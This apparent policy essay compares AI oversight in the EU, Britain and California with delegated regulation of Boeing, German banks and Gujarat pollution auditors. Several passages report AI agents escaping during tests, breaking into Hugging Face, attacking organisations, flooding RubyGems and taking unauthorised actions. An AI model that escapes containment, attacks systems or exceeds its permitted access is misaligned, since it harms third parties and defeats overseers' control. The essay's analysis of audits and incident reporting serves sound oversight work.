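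The companies' leverage was limited because the Act lets the Commission write common rules itself if a code fails. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek is not on the list. The signatories now have a task force on how to apply the code, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, so they have kept regular contact with the officials who enforce it.

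A dispute over energy disclosure shows how much power the code's drafters had. The Act requires developers to document how much energy their models consume, but the code appears to excuse them when they lack the data. In October 2025 the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman that this contradicted the law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission had told him that it could only approve or reject the code as a whole. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to justify that view (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). If the Commission is right, officials who find that one clause contradicts the Act must either accept it or reject a code that took nine months to write.

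### Simplification and the first use of the new powers

Technology companies and many of their customers wanted the EU to delay enforcing the Act. The Commission refused in July 2025, but four months later it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules on AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. According to the law firm CMS, the delay happened because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to set up. Both problems were real, but neither is evidence that sixteen months was the right length.

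The Omnibus did not delay frontier developers' duties for the models themselves. Those duties had applied since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine the developers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Google and Microsoft gained something from the Omnibus because they also sell products that the high-risk rules cover. But if the Commission had been deferring to frontier developers in particular, the model rules would have been the obvious ones to postpone.

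The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to a model and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The unit that uses these powers had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, though a panel of 60 independent scientists now supports it. In late August the office sent its first formal requests. Some went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

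Later events show how much a legal duty to report incidents depends on the company. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped onto the internet during an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said they had reported incidents but officials lacked the whole picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

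LawAI explains why a company might lawfully have left an incident unreported. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to property, which probably means physical objects, so a purely digital break-in might not count. The Commission's guidelines and the code both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. The Act may also not apply to a model that a company never meant to sell in Europe, and an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that break-in anyway, but it did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of software packages.

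The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. So far it has only asked for information. Researchers, campaign groups and two MEPs argue in an open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as how much computing power went into a model.

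### British expertise and British law

Britain's AI Security Institute has about three times as many technical staff as the EU unit has people but, unlike the EU unit, no legal right to see a model. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and its government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July. Ministers put the bill off in early 2025, reportedly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. That summer the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he wanted a broader bill, which would also cover copyright and take longer. More than two years after the King's Speech, Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

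In the meantime the government signed three memoranda of understanding, none legally binding. It signed with Anthropic in February 2025, on the day it announced the institute's new name, with OpenAI in July and with Google DeepMind in December. In each, the company agreed to work with the institute on safety or security research, and the government agreed to explore using the company's technology. Anthropic's covers public services, OpenAI's mentions justice, defence and education, and Google DeepMind's includes an automated science laboratory and early access to scientific models for British researchers.

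The same department therefore tests the companies' models and promotes their use, which creates the same conflict of interest as buying from them. But there is no sign that the memoranda have led the institute to soften its findings. In August 2026 its testers caught unauthorised actions involving agents from two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic.

More expertise has brought the institute more independence in some decisions than in others. It can form its own view of a model, as it did with the preview of Mythos. But its expertise did not prevent the interruptions to its access in autumn 2026, which began with Mythos 5.1. Nor has that expertise led to a law, and it may have made one seem less urgent because ministers could point to tests already under way. Nobody has shown that this is why the bill stalled, and the wish to avoid a quarrel with Washington explains the delay at least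 as well.

Britain has skilled AI testers, but the legal powers they need belong to the EU's AI Office. With those powers, British testers could have demanded access to Mythos 5.1 in 2026. The EU officials who held the powers learned of some incidents from newspapers.

### California's second attempt

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it, along with investors, several Californian members of Congress and some university researchers. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic gave the bill cautious support after getting many of the amendments it had asked for, including one that stopped the state from seeking penalties for poor safety practices before any harm had occurred.

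Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it selected models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That is an argument for a broader law, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, is no broader in this respect. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047, and keeps its heaviest duties for developers that also have annual revenue over $500 million. His stated reason therefore does not explain the result very well, and industry's objections to cost and liability explain it better.

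Between the two bills, Newsom sought advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had co-founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which had also fought the bill. But the group as a whole did not appear to represent the industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) acknowledges 24 reviewers of its draft, none of whom has a listed affiliation with a frontier developer. They include Yoshua Bengio, who supported SB 1047, and Markus Anderljung, the first author of the 2023 paper on frontier regulation.

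The report proposed an approach it called "trust but verify", in which policymakers would require developers to publish information, draw on their expertise, and create ways to check their safety claims independently. It called whistleblower protection and outside evaluation key instruments, and recommended a system for reporting harmful events. It took no position on any bill. It deliberately left out jobs, the environment and many forms of misuse, because the group understood Newsom's request to be about frontier models.

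The table compares what the two bills asked of the largest developers.

| Provision | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Report incidents to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plan a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Yes | No |
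| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No |

Legislators kept provisions that require developers to disclose information and dropped those that would have allowed outside checks on developers or blocked a release. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. California's experts had recommended both trust and verification, and the state kept more of the first than the second.

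Companies were more relaxed about SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Legislators did not adopt that proposal, though the state may accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports. Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill to the end. The companies may have objected less because the bill was weaker, but also because most of them already had the documents it asked them to publish.

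SB 53's first big test went badly. LawAI found that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require an injury or death. Developers would often not have to report that a foreign state had stolen a model's weights, or that an agent had escaped and attacked another company. The reports they do file need only a "short and plain" description, and the emergency services office that receives them has no power to demand more. This left California's officials poorly informed, but the state moved to correct it within months. After the Hugging Face break-in, the governor ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a new definition of the incidents that developers must report.

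### How a company's document became a legal duty

The kind of safety plan that SB 53 requires originated with AI companies. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted together. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the commitments that companies made at the summit drew on these documents.

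The governments that met in Seoul got more companies to sign and set a deadline. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists 16 signatories, and four more companies joined later. The signatories promised to publish frameworks, to set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and would assess risks during training only "as appropriate", and no government could punish a company that did nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework by November 2025.

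Signatories to the European code must now send their frameworks and every update to the AI Office, which can ask questions, run its own tests and seek fines under the Act. The code also sets out what a framework should contain, including outside evaluation, in much more detail than the Seoul text does. But each developer still defines and justifies the level of risk it considers acceptable.

California's SB 53 extended the duty to large developers whether or not they had signed anything, so Meta could not avoid it by refusing to sign. Developers must publish their frameworks, and within 30 days of any important change they must publish the new version and their reasons for the change. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The law leaves the content almost entirely to the company, which must describe its thresholds but may set them wherever it likes.

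This gives developers an incentive to make vague commitments. Suppose one developer writes that it will stop training if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and another writes that it "may consider" stopping. If both find that a model can do this and keep training, the state can fine the first developer but probably not the second.

Companies' safety frameworks were already weak on paper before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8, with a median of 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. A company that copied the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored 54 per cent, so part of the weakness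 was a choice. The scores measure only written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) followed 710 commitments in companies' frameworks through twelve revisions and compared each change with what the company had announced. Companies did not disclose about 64 per cent of important changes, or 30 per cent if a vague mention of the general subject counts as disclosure. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies were more likely to stay silent about a weakening (70 per cent) than a strengthening (52 per cent).

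A language model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and only Zhu, who had designed the method, checked it. Zhu's corrections made the companies look slightly better, which is reassuring, but a second human reader would help. Only Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each recent revision. The finding matters for the law because neither the EU nor California requires a company to list its changes. California asks for a justification, but a company can explain in general terms why it revised a document without mentioning that it dropped a particular test.

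This is delegation more than deference, as the opening section defines them, because legislators said openly what they were leaving to the companies. Dessein's theory suggests that delegation can work well when the informed side's interests are close to the public's, and better if the law sets minimum requirements. The European Union's requirements are procedural, such as who must test a model, while California requires a published plan. Neither government set a minimum level of safety, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to measure one, so the developer is left to make the hardest judgement, which is how safe a model must be.

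### Why three cases cannot isolate a cause

The three governments differ in at least five ways, so almost any explanation of why their rules differ will fit. Europe got outside evaluation into its rules and Britain has no rules, but this is weak evidence that legal power matters more than expertise, because the two also differ in the size of their markets, in how much they fear American retaliation and in when they tried to legislate. Most of the frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so their taxes, jobs and threats to leave weigh more on politicians there.

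The cases are not independent either. The same companies lobbied all three governments and gave them the same framework documents. Britain helped obtain the promises in Seoul that the European code built on, and OpenAI wanted California to accept that code in place of the state's own rules. If European drafters had made different choices, Californian legislators might have too.

Comparisons within one government are more useful, because the market, the officials and the political pressure stay the same. The leaked European papers show Google and Microsoft asking for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional, and getting it. But the campaigners who published the papers had an incentive to pick requests that succeeded. A fair test would list every change that developers and civil society groups asked for between the second and third drafts, and count how many each side got.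 The Commission holds the written comments and could publish them.

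## Evidence from aviation, banking and pollution audits

Regulators in aviation, banking and pollution control have relied on companies' knowledge for decades. In each field, investigators or economists later compared companies' reports with what happened.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new airliner is safe, but manufacturers employ far more engineers than it does. It therefore lets some of their employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. For many years the FAA appointed these people individually, and they dealt with FAA specialists. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the programme Boeing used for the 737 MAX, the FAA gave the authority to the company, which chose and managed the employees. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, according to World of Aviation.

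The MAX was a new version of a plane that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. That sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both times the software repeatedly forced the nose down and the plane crashed, killing 346 people in total.

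The FAA delegated certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing partly to make use of the company's knowledge, but Boeing did not share some of its most important knowledge about MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result catastrophic. Certification guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the session. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

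The House staff blamed "grossly insufficient oversight", which they attributed to regulatory capture. The inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that weak guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Both findings can be right, because an agency can follow a process that leaves the crucial judgement to the company. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, reported that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

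The evidence that the FAA lacked information is stronger than the evidence that Boeing set out to capture the agency. All these investigators also started from a disaster, so the MAX case shows how delegation can fail but not how often it does. The Department of Transportation's inspector general notes that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record, and the agency built that record while delegating.

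In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each employee whom an airliner manufacturer picks for delegated work, and it assigns its own advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these employees face fines. Manufacturers must disclose any system that can control a critical function without a pilot's command. Before delegating findings on a critical design feature, the FAA must also check the assumptions about how people will respond to it, as it should have done for MCAS.

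In 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still affect their pay and furlough ranking. Nobody ran the old and new rules side by side, so it is hard to say how much the law has improved safety.

### German banks and their own risk models

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders take the first losses when loans go bad. Under Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, a bank needed about €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company without collateral, whether the company was thriving or nearly bankrupt. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year, using their own statistical models, which supervisors had to approve. A bank needed less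 capital for a loan if its model gave the borrower a lower chance of default.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this worked, using the German central bank's records of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's own risk estimates set the capital for some of its loans but not for others. The bank had to estimate the risk of both groups, which allowed the study to compare them.

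Suppose two banks lend to the same toolmaker, and each estimates the chance that it will default within a year. One bank's estimate determines how much capital that bank needs, while the other bank is still waiting for approval to use its estimate this way. The two estimates should be close. But for the same company in the same year, the estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not.

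The table shows averages for all loans from the 45 banks that adopted their own models. The interest rates come from a smaller sample.

| | Estimate set the bank's capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The same banks underestimated defaults when a low estimate saved them money, and somewhat overestimated them when nothing depended on the estimate. They also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk.

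The gap between reported and actual default rates was widest where underestimating risk saved banks the most capital. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, they reported an average default risk of 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent defaulted. Banks held about €1.90 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending on these loans, but the actual default rate required €6.10. Across all the loans under the banks' own models, Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 per cent more for the unsecured part. Less well-capitalised banks, which had more to gain from underestimating risk, also gave lower estimates for the same borrower than better-capitalised banks did.

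It is less clear how the estimates became too low. Banks did not noticeably cut their estimates for existing loans when these moved to the new system, a change supervisors might have spotted. Most of the problem came from new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Loan officers may have had less reason to record doubts about a borrower's management, since doubts now cost the bank money. The bank with the most optimistic estimate may also have tended to win the borrower's business, in which case nobody had to lower an estimate deliberately. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, and they say their evidence fits a naive supervisor as well as a captured one.

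Banks that used their own models increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to other banks. Only large banks could afford the modelling, and those that used it already had average assets a hundred times those of the rest. Some borrowers presumably benefited, and Behn and colleagues do not judge whether the reform did more good than harm. But a rule meant to make banks safer gave the largest ones an advantage and left them with less capital than regulators had intended.

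Regulators responded by limiting the banks' discretion. Basel III sets minimum values for some estimates, and a bank's own models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method would give. Economists recommend this kind of floor when an informed party has a known bias. The European Central Bank also began a review in 2017 that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would adapt their behaviour to those too.

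The same could happen to a safety test at an AI company. As long as the result only informs the company's own engineers, they have good reason to make the test as hard as possible. Once a high score would delay a launch, someone has a reason to stop testing early or interpret an ambiguous result generously, without recording anything false.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Gujarat evidence comes from a randomised experiment, so it is the best of the three on what an independent check can do. Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting factories in the Indian state to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions every year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could take at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for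 an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile mill, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put about half of them under new rules for two years:

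- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat one in five of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. Auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

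The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges took readings at a sample of plants in both groups, so the researchers could compare each auditor's figure with an independent one.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance, and the new rules cut that share by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

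The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Part of the estimated drop comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

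The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They did so because an honest report was likely to bring them a penalty. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, officials threatened closure or cut off its utilities more than 70 per cent of the time, but they did so less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant was only slightly over.

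Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors they checked.

Gujarat adopted much of the scheme in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Academic auditors recheck the work. 3ie, which funded the study, attributes the reform partly to broad agreement, even among factories and auditors, that the old system was failing. AI developers and their critics have not reached similar agreement about outside testing.

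### Designing a check on an AI developer

Random assignment and central payment change an outside auditor's incentive to tell the truth, but they do not help the auditor find out what only insiders know. An auditor who spent a day at Boeing would probably not have heard about the simulator session, but an employee with delegated authority might have, and the 2020 law tries to make it safe for such employees to speak to the FAA. AI regulators could combine the two approaches by giving a few named employees a protected way to contact officials and having outsiders repeat some of the company's tests.

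Back-checks can be inexpensive because testers need not repeat every test. Suppose officials repeat a random one in five of a developer's tests. If ten of the developer's results are misleading, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. If only two are misleading, it is 36 per cent. Random checks are therefore good at discouraging habitual misreporting but much worse at finding a single decisive error. Results that would stop a release, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, need checking every time.

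Someone in government also has to be able to question the assumptions behind a result. Repeating Boeing's calculations would have produced the same answer if the tester had also assumed that pilots respond in four seconds. The German supervisors examined models one at a time and never saw the interest rates on the loans, which would have warned them that banks considered some "safe" loans risky. A comparable warning for AI might be, for instance, that a developer restricts its own staff's use of a model it describes to officials as low risk.

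Honest findings also need to be backed by penalties. The Gujarat plants responded mostly to the risk of losing their power supply, and OpenAI's June blueprint would give the federal testing centre no comparable penalty to impose.

### Where frontier AI differs

Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants, while Sexton counted only seven frontier models, each from a different company. Seven companies are too few to learn much from assigning auditors randomly. An auditor may also need months to understand a developer's systems, so changing auditors every year could do more harm than good. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors and suggest longer assignments. Officials could instead randomise which tests they repeat, since each company runs hundreds.

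Having so few clients also makes it hard for an auditor to be financially independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessments of the leading developers, notes that the usual threshold for concern under rules elsewhere is one client providing 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, for equal fees, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 per cent and more than ten to stay below 10. It would also need other work, as the proposal suggests. The proposal adds that few people have the technical skill to audit these developers and that many of them own shares in the companies.

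AI testing also lacks settled procedures. In Gujarat, an auditor and a college engineer used the same procedure to measure the same pollutant in the same chimney, so a large gap between their readings suggested that one was wrong. Two honest teams testing a model's hacking ability can get very different results if one gives the model ten times as much computing power. Paying AI auditors for accuracy would first require agreement on a test procedure, and developers would probably have a large part in writing it.

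Using more than 200,000 loan records, Behn and colleagues could also compare each estimate with what the borrower did over the next year. If a developer says that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of helping to cause a catastrophe, officials learn almost nothing about whether the figure is right from a year without one. They can more easily check other claims, such as how often safeguards block a harmful request or how often an agent takes an unauthorised action, and it would make sense to begin with those.

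The difference that is hardest to address is that an AI developer may not know how risky its own model is. Gujarat's plants could have learned their true emissions by paying for an honest reading, and the banks' interest rates suggest that they had a fair idea of the risk. Boeing is a closer comparison because its engineers were partly wrong about how pilots would behave, but the test pilot's reaction gave them a clear warning. An AI developer may have no such warning before a model does something new, and an honest, independent auditor using the same tests would miss it too. Randomly assigning auditors cannot fix that, but better research might, as might auditors who are free to try tests that the developer has not thought of.

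### Who has adopted these features

Some AI schemes from 2025 and 2026 include parts of the Gujarat design. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AEF-1, the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, emphasizes independence, and an auditor's pay should not depend on the result. This rule is useful but weaker than Gujarat's, because a developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different auditor next time. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

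Anthropic's June 2026 framework included random assignment of auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment, but its October bill dropped it. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes paying auditors from a central fund, as the experiment did, and capping their revenue from any one developer. Gujarat's own limits and rotation rules did not stop auditors from inventing pollution readings, which is a reason not to rely on caps alone.

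The self-policing accord that the companies signed in September 2026 resembles Gujarat's old system, because each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The government's testing centre could repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests without waiting for Congress, if the companies agreed to give it access. It would need more staff and permission to publish its findings.
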